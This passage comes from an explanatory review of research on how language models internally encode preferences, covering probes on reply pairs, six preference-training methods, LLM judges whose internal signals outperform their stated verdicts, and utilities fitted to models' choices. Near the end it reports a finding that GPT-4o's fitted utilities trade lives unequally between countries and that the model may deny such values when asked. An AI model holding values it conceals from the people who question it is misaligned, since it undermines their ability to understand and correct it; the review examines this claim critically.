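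The July correction fixed the leaks but understated the difference probe's accuracy, at 56.5%. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, and Kirin's software had kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, so the two inputs were identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The difference, and therefore the margin, was zero in all 649 pairs, and the test counted each one as an error. For the third version, Kirin kept the end of the conversation instead and gave half credit for ties. Accuracy rose to 60.6% with activations from all four passes, and was 61.5% with the last pass alone.

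The remaining signal is weak but probably real. Always choosing the longer reply would be right only 52.9% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif, using other models and just 500 labeled pairs, reached 57% to 62% on the same dataset. The maximum possible accuracy is probably higher than they suggest. They consider their results close to the limit because annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of pairs. But if all annotators make random errors at the same rate, 63% agreement means that each gives the more common answer about 75% of the time. A perfect predictor could therefore reach about 75%, which is roughly what full reward models achieve.

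### A stored comparison or two separate scores

Even a correctly tested linear probe can't show whether a model stores preference as a comparison. Write w for the probe's weights and h_A and h_B for the activations of the two replies. Then

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the earlier example, A's own score is 1.3 and B's is 0.1, and subtracting them gives the same margin of 1.2. A linear probe on differences is therefore a score for each reply followed by a subtraction, just as in a reward model.

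The 63-point gap in Kirin's first version came partly from comparing two different tasks, labeling single replies and ranking pairs. Suppose the single-reply probe scores two good replies, giving 3 to the preferred one and 2 to the other, and labels anything above 0 as preferred. It gets one label wrong but ranks the pair correctly. When Kirin used the single-reply probe to rank the same pairs, the difference probe's advantage shrank to 1.3 points with all four passes. With the last pass alone, the advantage was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

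A preference that existed only as a comparison could be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Separate scores cannot reproduce that pattern, but a nonlinear network that reads both replies' activations could. Kirin also tested small networks of both kinds. Those that scored each reply separately were right about 65% of the time. The estimated accuracy of those that read both replies together was slightly higher, but too uncertain to establish a real advantage.

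This procedure also can't show whether the model compares A and B, because the model reads them in separate runs. A's activations can't contain information about B, so any comparison happens in the probe or network that researchers add afterward. To look for a comparison in the model's own activations, researchers would need to put both replies in one text.

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) tried something similar with everyday events, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles or one that hurts the gums. They used embeddings, which are activations that summarize a whole text. A single direction identified the more pleasant event in 73.7% of pairs when they analyzed differences between paired texts, and in 68.4% when they analyzed events separately. But only some of the paired texts mentioned both events, and the method for finding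 the direction also changed, so the higher accuracy doesn't establish that the model stored a comparison.

### Six training methods compared

Preference training might change how easily a probe can separate preferred replies from rejected ones. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tested this with six training methods on three small open models. They fitted a probe at every layer, using 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Besides DPO and SimPO, the methods were:

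- PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for training on rewards.
- GRPO, which writes several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
- KTO, which learns from single replies labeled good or bad.
- ORPO, which trains a model to imitate preferred replies while reducing the odds of rejected ones.

The table shows each probe's accuracy at its best layer:

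| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to separate in all three models. PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO lowered accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM.

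To find out why, Sinha and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept. They followed one highly active feature in each model family. ORPO weakened this feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM, while KTO made it vary more from text to text. However, a feature that is active on a lot of text may not represent preference. They also report a dictionary of 4,096 entries but feature numbers as high as 15,132, so some detail of this setup must be wrong.

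Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models to show how each feature changed. Every training method preserved most of the original features. They report that KTO also added useful new ones, while DPO rotated shared features to new directions and ORPO weakened them. But rotation alone can't explain DPO's lower accuracy, because they fitted a new probe to each model, and a new probe can learn a signal's new direction. Some information would also have to be lost or mixed with other signals. About 95% of the crosscoders' features were inactive by the end of training, so these conclusions depend on the remaining 5% or so.

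Sinha and colleagues also attribute KTO's success to a heavier penalty for bad replies, which is doubtful because their settings gave good and bad replies equal weight. The data may have contributed, since they trained KTO on a version of UltraFeedback that labels single replies and drew the probe's examples from the version that matched each method. DPO and SimPO shared a version, as did PPO and GRPO, so comparisons within those pairs are more reliable. Those comparisons still show that the choice of method matters, with GRPO ahead of PPO in all three models and SimPO ahead of DPO in two.

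All the accuracies may be too high, because Sinha and colleagues used the same mirrored rows that misled Kirin and don't report keeping each pair together when they split the data. Their probe reached 89% on Qwen before any added training, whereas the explicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback averaged 75% on new pairs. The two studies used different versions of the dataset, which could account for some of the gap. Sinha and colleagues also tested only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on one dataset, whose labels came from an AI model.

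Easier separation didn't lead to better answers. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers out of 10, KTO slightly lowered the average for all three models. ORPO cut Llama's average from 6.33 to 2.12, but a probe could still pick the preferred reply from the model's activations 78.6% of the time.

### Whether preference training creates the signal

Sinha and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions, so their baseline doesn't show where the signal came from. Galatolo and Beloucif compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with later versions that had undergone instruction tuning and preference training. Probe accuracy was similar before and after this additional training, though slightly higher before it for Llama 3.2 and slightly higher after it for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

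The choice of dataset made a larger difference. The probe's accuracy was about 60% on HH-RLHF but above 75% on Nectar, in which GPT-4 ranked replies from several models. To check that the models hadn't memorized Nectar's labels, Galatolo and Beloucif tested Llama 2, which came out four months before the dataset, and the probe still reached 78.3%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They fitted probes to two Qwen3 models with and without extra training on about 95,000 preference pairs. Skipping that training lowered average accuracy on four ranking benchmarks by only 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one. In the pleasantness experiment, Freire and colleagues found their direction without labels and needed them only to tell which end meant "more pleasant".

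Most of the signal that linear probes detect therefore seems to come from learning to predict text. Preference training can make that signal easier or harder to read, depending on the method. But the signal may reflect something that only correlates with preference. In Nectar, for instance, a probe could do well by recognizing replies written by stronger models.

Preference training may also teach a model to use information it already had. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen 3 0.6B to choose between Nectar replies, it was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. A probe on its activations was right 75.3% of the time, so the activations contained information about the preference that the model failed to use in its answers.

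Training toward one group's preferences might also hide another's. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many places, and found that in Llama 3.2 1B, the average activations for preferred and rejected replies were closer together after preference training than before. They argue that preference-trained models are poor judges for groups outside the mainstream. The evidence so far is limited, because two averages can move closer without making individual pairs harder to separate.

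### Whether the margin measures strength

These accuracies measure only how often a probe picks the reply people preferred. A probe also gives a margin between the two replies, but so would a probe with random weights. As with reward models, the margin tends to be larger when the replies differ more in any respect. Its size is evidence that the model represents strength of preference only if it matches separate measurements of that strength, such as human grades or the share of people who prefer each reply.

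The scale of the margins also depends on how researchers fit the probe. When a probe has more inputs than training examples, it can usually separate the training pairs perfectly. Increasing the weights then keeps reducing the loss, so they grow until something limits them. In Sinha and colleagues' Llama experiment, the overall size of the probe's weights was 48.0 after GRPO and 14.5 after KTO, even though KTO made the replies easier to separate. Weight size is a poor measure of preference strength here because the two probes read different layers, where activations can have different scales.

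The distance between groups of replies can be misleading in a similar way. Galatolo and Beloucif report that preferred and rejected replies lie 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations apart across all dimensions together. A gap that wide along a single direction would normally let a probe classify more than 90% of replies correctly, far above the accuracy they found. When they used their probe to label new training data, they recorded only which reply scored higher, not by how much.

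A direct test would fit a probe to binary choices, then check whether its margins on new pairs are larger when people rated one reply "much better" than when they rated it "slightly better". The difference should exceed what random directions produce. None of the studies above reports such a test. The few probes fitted to graded labels mostly predict ratings of single replies. For example, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) fitted a linear layer to such ratings, but used activations from a network already trained as a reward model.

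The word-order experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to fitting a probe to the share of people who prefer each option. But they calculated the shares from counts of phrases in web text, not from people's judgments of replies.

In *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a probe predicted experts' satisfaction scores, from 1 to 5, for 700 conversations. Agreement with the experts was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes large errors more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On the human ratings in HelpSteer2, agreement was 0.75 for complexity and 0.70 for verbosity, but only 0.50 for correctness. Probes can therefore predict graded human ratings from activations, though more reliably for style than for correctness. However, the prompts raised the question of how satisfactory each conversation was, so this method is close to asking the model for a judgment.

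Wang and colleagues' ProbeRM applies five probes to the activations of a model that only reads the prompt and reply. The probes cover accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. The team fitted them to scores from 1 to 5 from two AI models, so they test for graded quality as rated by AI. After the team removed what the five scores had in common, each probe's predictions still correlated with the AI ratings for its own quality, at 0.59 to 0.79.

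Wang and colleagues then had one of the two AI models that supplied the ratings make 200 good replies worse in one respect at a time, and people checked the edits. The accuracy edits lowered the accuracy score in 88% of cases, but by only 0.15 points on average. The clarity edits lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86. The overall score is the average of all five scores, and none of them fell by more than 0.15 after the accuracy edits, so the overall score can't have either. After the clarity edits, it would have fallen by 0.36 even if the other three scores hadn't changed. The clarity edits may have been more severe. If they weren't, these margins reflect a heavier penalty for unclear writing than for false statements.

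## Models as judges: stated verdicts and internal signals

The models in the last section only read the replies. Engineers more often ask a model to judge replies, either by picking the better of two or by grading one at a time. They use its answers to compare chatbots or label training data.

### Four ways to get a grade

Suppose a prompt asks a judge to rate a reply from 1 to 5 and write only the number. The simplest grade is that number, called the stated rating.

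The probability-weighted rating instead uses the judge's probabilities for all five numbers, multiplying each number by its probability and adding up the results:

| | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Likeliest rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10% | 55% | 35% | 4 | 4.25 |
| Reply B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.70 |

For reply A, the sum is 0.10 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 4.25. The judge's most likely rating is 4 for both replies, but A's weighted rating is 0.55 higher.

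A third method is to ask the model whether the reply is good, yes or no, and use the probability of "yes" as the grade. The fourth, the only one that needs labelled examples, is to fit a probe to the activations at the position where the rating would appear.

### Why stated ratings are coarse

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 judge models rate replies to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The most consistent judges gave a reply their most common rating for it only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. Always choosing the most likely token would remove this variation, but the ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B's ratings averaged between 7 and 8 on a scale of 1 to 10, even for the replies that GPT-4 had judged worse.

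Crowding leads to ties. Llama 70B gave the reply that GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher rating in 50.1% of pairs on the five-point scale. If ties count as agreement, the figure is 92.6%. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties:

| Scale | Preferred reply rated higher | Tie | Preferred reply rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

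Moving to a ten-point scale reduced ties by about 15 percentage points. Correct rankings rose by 11 percentage points and wrong ones by 4, so the judge could distinguish many of the tied replies, but the original scale had too few ratings to show this.

### Good rankings and bad grades

Girrbach and colleagues then compared the four methods on two kinds of test. Ten collections of pairs tested whether the preferred reply scored higher, with ties broken at random. Seven sets of ratings, from people or GPT-4, tested whether the grades correlated with the ratings of single replies. These are the averages for two judges:

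| Method | Phi-4: pairs correct | Phi-4: correlation | Qwen3 14B: pairs correct | Qwen3 14B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating, 1 to 10 | 74% | 0.59 | 74% | 0.53 |
| Probability-weighted | 80% | 0.59 | 64% | 0.29 |
| Probability of "yes" | 76% | 0.52 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Probe | 80% | 0.46 | 78% | 0.48 |

For Phi-4, weighting ratings by probability improved the rankings but not the correlation, so the extra detail mostly helped to break ties. The highest correlations for any judge were about 0.6. For Qwen3, a probe or the probability of "yes" ranked replies better than a stated rating did, but graded them worse.

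A judge model's probability of answering "yes" makes a poor grade for a reply because most of these probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. Suppose people rate three replies 3, 4 and 5, and the judge's log-odds of "yes" are 2, 5 and 8. The log-odds are evenly spaced, like the ratings, but the probabilities are 0.881, 0.993 and 0.9997. These are in the right order, but the gap between the first two is about 18 times as large as the gap between the last two.

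Shifting and rescaling the scores can't help here because it leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged, although Girrbach and colleagues say it effectively solves such calibration problems. Converting the probabilities back to log-odds might help, since that undoes the squeezing near 0 and 1. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the same squeezing made their probes grade badly, because training pushed the probes' outputs toward 0 or 1.

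Qwen3's weighted ratings may be poor simply because Qwen models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0". If a judge assigns 60% probability to 10 and 40% to 9, its weighted rating should be 9.6. A program that reads only the next token would count the 60% as a rating of 1 and get 4.2.

### Finding the preferred side without labels

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, probed judges that were given both options together. For example, they gave a judge two summaries followed by a sentence stating that the more coherent one is Choice 1, then ran the same text again with "2" as the last token.

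Subtracting the activations at the last token cancels whatever the two runs have in common. Maiya and colleagues also removed the average effect of the tokens "1" and "2". The remaining difference should depend largely on which statement fits the summaries. A supervised probe is trained on these differences with human labels. The unsupervised version uses the direction along which the differences vary most.

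Across models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, unsupervised probes agreed with human labels better than the judges' own answers did in all but one comparison, which involved the smallest model. Supervised probes usually did better still, but the unsupervised ones transferred better to new tasks. In Llama 3.1 70B, an unsupervised probe fitted on news summaries scored 0.99 out of 1 at choosing sensible story endings, compared with 0.87 for a supervised probe.

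Such wide transfer suggests that the direction represents something general. It might represent which option is better, or only whether the last statement agrees with the text before it. Maiya and colleagues similarly suggest that the probes may detect a model's belief in text already written rather than the evaluation itself.

Three of the six datasets had graded human ratings, but Maiya and colleagues converted these into pairs, so their results show only which item in each pair a probe picks.

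### The gap between verdicts and activations

Judges do worst when the weaker answer looks better. The adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that doesn't but is longer or more polished. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on it and averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers. The verdicts' agreement rate with the human labels was only 0.456, which is worse than guessing. On the easy part of LLMBar, the median judge scored 0.89.

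A probe fitted to the same judges' activations reached 0.846 on pairs it hadn't seen. The activations contain information that predicts the human labels, but that information might not be about quality. Always choosing the shorter answer has an accuracy of 0.799 on this benchmark, and a probe trained on the benchmark's labels could learn that rule.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this objection in two ways. First, they removed from the activations everything that could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. A probe trained on what remained still scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 when they shuffled the labels. Second, they tested pairs balanced for length, on which a probe scored 0.684 and the stated verdicts scored 0.482.

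Nearly half of the probe's advantage over guessing disappears once the nine surface features are removed. The rest could reflect quality or other surface features. Removing the nine may also remove some of the quality signal, since an answer's length can be part of what makes it good or bad.

The gap shrinks or vanishes on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
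|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The first column of numbers is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the answers' lengths. On benchmarks where this classifier is more accurate, the probe tends to improve more on the judge's verdict from a single ordering of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that length is a warning sign that a judge's output has gone wrong. But a probe that had only learned length would produce the same pattern, so the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations. On RewardBench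 2, removing the surface features left the probe only 0.086 above its score with shuffled labels.

Labels also explain some of the gap, because the probe learned from labeled examples and the judges had none. When Mukherjee and Sitaram gave both methods 256 labels, light fine-tuning raised the judges' accuracy on LLMBar to 0.881, compared with 0.774 for a small probe. The probes also generalized poorly across benchmarks. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 0.29 on RewardBench 2, and probes tested on a benchmark left out of training beat the judges' verdicts on only one of eight. A version that pooled the datasets gained 0.03.

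Maiya and colleagues ran a stricter test on LLMBar. They trained their probes only on its ordinary pairs and tested them on its adversarial ones, so the probes couldn't learn the adversarial pattern from the labels. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probes' scores fell, but they fell less than the scores of the judge's own answers on every part of the benchmark except one. This is better evidence that a judge's activations can favor the right answer when its verdict doesn't.

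### Changing a judge's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched activations in 41 judges to find where in the network a verdict forms. They ran each judge on a pair of answers in one order, then copied in activations from a run with the answers swapped. At each of ten depths, they checked whether the patch changed the verdict in most of the 8 to 12 pairs tested.

For the median judge, the earliest depth at which the verdict could be changed was 0.58 of the way through the network. Applying the model's own final output step to earlier layers first made the verdict readable at a median depth of 0.91. In a model with 40 layers, that would mean the verdict can be changed at about layer 23 but not read this way until about layer 36. The verdict could be changed at an earlier layer than it could be read in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

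These edits show that middle layers influence the verdict, though swapping the answers also swaps their lengths and positions. Judges whose verdicts could be changed at earlier layers didn't gain more from a probe.

Mukherjee and Sitaram located some of the biases more precisely. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut the preference for one position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction that represents length changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judges agreed with people no more often than before. If the judges' verdicts were sound apart from the length bias, removing it should have improved them, so length bias alone doesn't explain the judges' errors.

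Maiya and colleagues tested whether the directions their probes found influence the models' judgments. They deleted each direction from the last token's activations at every layer of five models while the models judged pairs from MT-Bench. The models' scores changed by at most 0.03, so the directions had almost no influence even though the probes could decode information from them. The models may hold the same information along other directions, or may use different features to reach a judgment than to assess a statement about it.

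Reward models have a similar gap. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, the models' final scores had a rank correlation of 0.055 with human labels, while the best middle layer reached 0.355. The final scores barely tracked the labels on this material, and picking the best of many layers biases the comparison toward the middle layers. Even so, the final score may leave out useful information that the network computed in earlier layers.

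### One evaluator for several answer formats

A judge's answer can also change with the format of the question. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Gemma-3-12B read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

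Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause in five models and five tasks: grammar, logical consistency, sentence similarity, the sentiment of reviews, and the quality of chatbot replies. They ran pairs of prompts, one deserving a high rating and the other a low rating, and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference in the weighted rating. They repeated this with questions that had answers such as "Yes" and "No".

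They call the part common to both formats the Latent Evaluator. Separate branches, mostly in late layers, turn its result into a number or a word. Disabling the shared part made the ratings collapse. In four of the five models, disabling it generally hurt performance on knowledge tests less than disabling the same number of random components.

If the shared part carries the judgment, copying its activations from one format to another should transfer the judgment. Feldhus and colleagues copied them from a prompt that deserved a 5 into a question the model would otherwise have answered negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer flipped at least 99% of the time on four tasks. The method usually failed elsewhere. Of the 24 model-task combinations they report, six had flip rates above 90% and eleven had rates below 10%.

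Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output branches, which may not work with activations from another format. They acknowledge that the shared part's activations might also differ between formats. The transfer test can't show which explanation is correct.

Steering a model along a direction taken from grammar ratings also raised its ratings of logical consistency, and the effect grew smoothly with the strength of the steering. In Gemma-3-12B, random directions of the same size lowered the ratings. So within one format, different tasks seem to share a direction that controls the rating.

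Feldhus and colleagues took a direction from yes-or-no questions about similarity and added it while five models gave numerical ratings. This mostly failed to raise the ratings, which on average fell in two models, barely changed in two others, and rose by 0.4 in the fifth. If both formats used a single internal scale, adding the direction should have raised the ratings more consistently. The evidence that the two formats share some components is stronger than the evidence that they share a single scale.

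Strong steering also gave good and bad texts nearly the same rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the grammar direction raised the average rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94, while the standard deviation fell from 1.53 to 0.05. This shows that the direction can raise the rating, but not that the model normally sets it according to how good a text is.

### Evidence about the size of the difference

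Most of the results from judges' activations concern which answer is better. A few come from datasets with graded human ratings.

Mukherjee and Sitaram used two datasets in Indian languages, where model judges graded one answer at a time against a rubric. They expected no benefit from reading the activations, because a judge that sees only one answer can't favor it over another for being longer or coming first. On one dataset, the rank correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' stated scores and 0.017 for a probe. On the other, it was 0.013 for the stated scores and −0.053 for the probe.

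The prediction held, but the result is uninformative because neither signal tracked the human scores at all. Each dataset supplied only 80 scores, and a probe can't learn much from so few. The result doesn't show what happens on tasks that judges can do.

Lai and colleagues (2025) had more success with a method called LAGER. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, LAGER combines the model's scores for the rating tokens across layers, whereas an ordinary judge uses only the last layer. It needs no training and improved correlation with human ratings of single replies on three datasets.

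Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, provide the most direct test of grading. Two judges with 27 billion parameters graded 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and three experts had done the same. Each judge's score was its weighted rating, rounded to a whole number. The probes used a few dozen sparse-autoencoder features and learned from 1,280 of the summaries. The table shows agreement with the experts on the other 320, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance:

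| Criterion | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though the two differences for relevance could be due to chance. A classifier that used only surface features of the summaries scored no higher than 0.138.

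A judge can rank texts in roughly the right order and still grade them badly, as the fluency scores show. Experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, but Gemma 3 matched the experts' rating only 13% of the time, usually because it gave a lower score. Before rounding, both judges' scores still had modest positive rank correlations with the experts' ratings, at 0.25 and 0.30. The prompt may have caused some of the low scores, because it included an instruction to look for capitalization errors and the summaries were all in lowercase.

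To check how much of the problem came from the rating scale, Haldar and colleagues trained a simple model to predict expert ratings from each judge's five rating probabilities. Agreement on fluency rose to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5, which closed most of the gap to the probes. Much of the information that seemed hidden in the activations was therefore already in the output, but on the wrong scale. The remaining gap suggests that the activations hold some further information. But the training and test data include summaries by the same 16 systems, so a probe may partly be detecting which system wrote a summary.

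These grades are for single texts, and even accurate grades may not show accurately how much better one text is than another. The dataset has 16 summaries of each article, so it would be easy to test whether differences between the probes' grades match differences between the experts' ratings.

Feldhus and colleagues also compared internal signals with human labels. One signal was a single direction in one attention head, which they found by using the model's own ratings and no human labels. Averaging their rank correlations over the five models gives:

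| Signal | Sentence similarity | Sentiment of reviews | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest rating | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Probability-weighted rating | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Probe trained on human labels | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Single direction | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

All four signals track similarity and sentiment closely, and the human labels for those tasks have several levels, so judges evidently can represent degrees of some properties. Every signal does much worse on reply quality, which is closer to human preference. The labels for that task also record only which reply was chosen and which was rejected, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a judge represents how much better the chosen reply is.

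A judge's probabilities don't show how people's opinions are divided. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) compared judges' probability distributions with the distributions of human judgments. For judges without special training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two typically exceeded 2. A judge would have a divergence of about 2.2 if it gave a 0.01% chance to an answer that 30% of people choose. The weights in a weighted rating therefore can't be read as shares of people, which matters most for pairs that people disagree about.

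Asking more judges may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared the scores of 42 judges with human scores. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people do, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agree with each other. Combining judges moved the scores toward what the judges had in common, not toward the human scores. Training spread the scores further apart without bringing their pattern closer to the human one, so a trained judge can give larger margins that are no more accurate.

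## How strongly a model favours its own options

Besides judging replies on somebody else's behalf, a model can choose for itself, for instance by picking which of two tasks to carry out. If it makes many such choices, researchers can use them to fit a utility to each option. The margin between two options is the difference between their utilities.

### From choices to utilities

Researchers offer the model the same two options many times, in both orders, and count how often it picks each. They then usually fit a version of the Thurstone model in which every option's utility varies at random from one choice to the next. Option A's utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², and the model picks whichever option has the higher value on that occasion:

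P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, used here in place of the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. A program searches for the means and variances that best fit the observed percentages, and each option's mean serves as its utility.

Suppose a model chooses writing a story over solving an equation 69% of the time, the equation over proofreading a contract 93% of the time, and the story over the contract 98% of the time. Two quite different sets of numbers fit these choices equally well:

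| Task | First fit: mean | First fit: variance | Second fit: mean | Second fit: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 2.0 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| Equation | 1.5 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| Contract | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.03 |

Both fits rank the story above the equation and the equation above the contract. The gap between the equation and the contract is three times the gap between the story and the equation in the first fit, and six times in the second. These relative distances depend on how much of the inconsistency the fit attributes to each task. The forum report *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gets a unique answer only because it assumes that every task has the same variance.

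More options help because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of means and variances. With hundreds of options, the choices can constrain the distances quite tightly if normal curves describe the noise well.

Lopsided choices, like lopsided human votes, are weak evidence of how far apart two options are in utility. If a model picks A over B 20 times out of 20, the true probability of picking A is probably above 86%, but the gap in utility could be 1.5 times the noise in its choices or 15 times. Researchers therefore concentrate on pairs that seem close in utility and estimate large gaps by adding up many small ones.

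### Larger models choose more consistently

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected choices from 23 models. The options were 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer, required it to answer "A" or "B", and repeated the question ten times in each order. They used about 9,000 pairs to estimate a mean and a variance for each option, 1,000 values in total.

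Larger models were more decisive and more consistent. In the largest, the chance that the preferences among three options were circular fell below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices more accurately in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation 0.76).

In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a program that answers at random. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out preferences and 50.3% of the random program's. GPT-4o's choices therefore follow a stable order.

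However, like a reward model's accuracy, this figure depends only on which option ranks higher. The paper defines utilities as unique up to any change that preserves their order, so under its definition the distances between them have no meaning.

A test with lotteries comes closer to measuring how far apart the options are. The researchers fitted utilities to options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, then compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $100 has utility 2 and the lottery has utility 1, which is the average of the two. Squaring these utilities gives 0, 4 and 1. Their order is the same, but the lottery's utility no longer matches the average, which is now 2. So a model can pass this test only if the spacing of its utilities is right as well as their order.

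The average error fell as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.87 between error and MMLU scores. Error also fell with capability when the lottery was implicit, as when a model compared a party's election victory with victories by its individual candidates. This is the paper's best evidence that the distances between utilities carry information beyond their ranking. But some of the improvement may come from more consistent choices, since noisy answers make every estimate worse. Repeating the test with each utility replaced by its rank would show how much the fitted distances contribute.

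The largest models also gave their highest-utility answer to over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The utilities therefore predict more than "A" or "B" answers, but this measure, too, depends only on which option ranks highest.

### Answers that depend on the order

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and count it as a 50–50 preference. Averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better across a wide range of models.

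A fixed bias toward "A" would produce the same pattern whenever it outweighed the preference. A slight preference for the car and a slight preference for the money would then both count as exactly 50%. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can produce only 0%, 50% or 100%.

We can learn more about the strength of a preference from the amounts at which the model's answer changes. From these we can estimate that it values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000, much as Whitfill and Slocum's annotators put a dollar value on a better reply.

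### From utilities to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a life in another. For each country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants, then found the numbers at which two countries' curves gave the same utility. They report that GPT-4o is willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

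These ratios are very sensitive to small errors. One Japanese life has utility b_J, because ln(1) is 0, so the number of American lives with the same utility is e^((b_J − b_US) / a), where a is the slope of the American curve. If a is 0.5 and b_J − b_US is 1.15, one Japanese life matches about 10 American lives. If b_J − b_US is 0.80, it matches about 5.

The claim about trading lives also goes far beyond what the model did, which was to answer "A" or "B" to questions about hypothetical events. The headline result would lead a reader to expect GPT-4o to favor Japanese patients when allocating medicine, which the experiment didn't test. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's. Mazeika and colleagues think the fitted utilities reveal values that such a denial hides, but the model may just be responding differently to two different questions.

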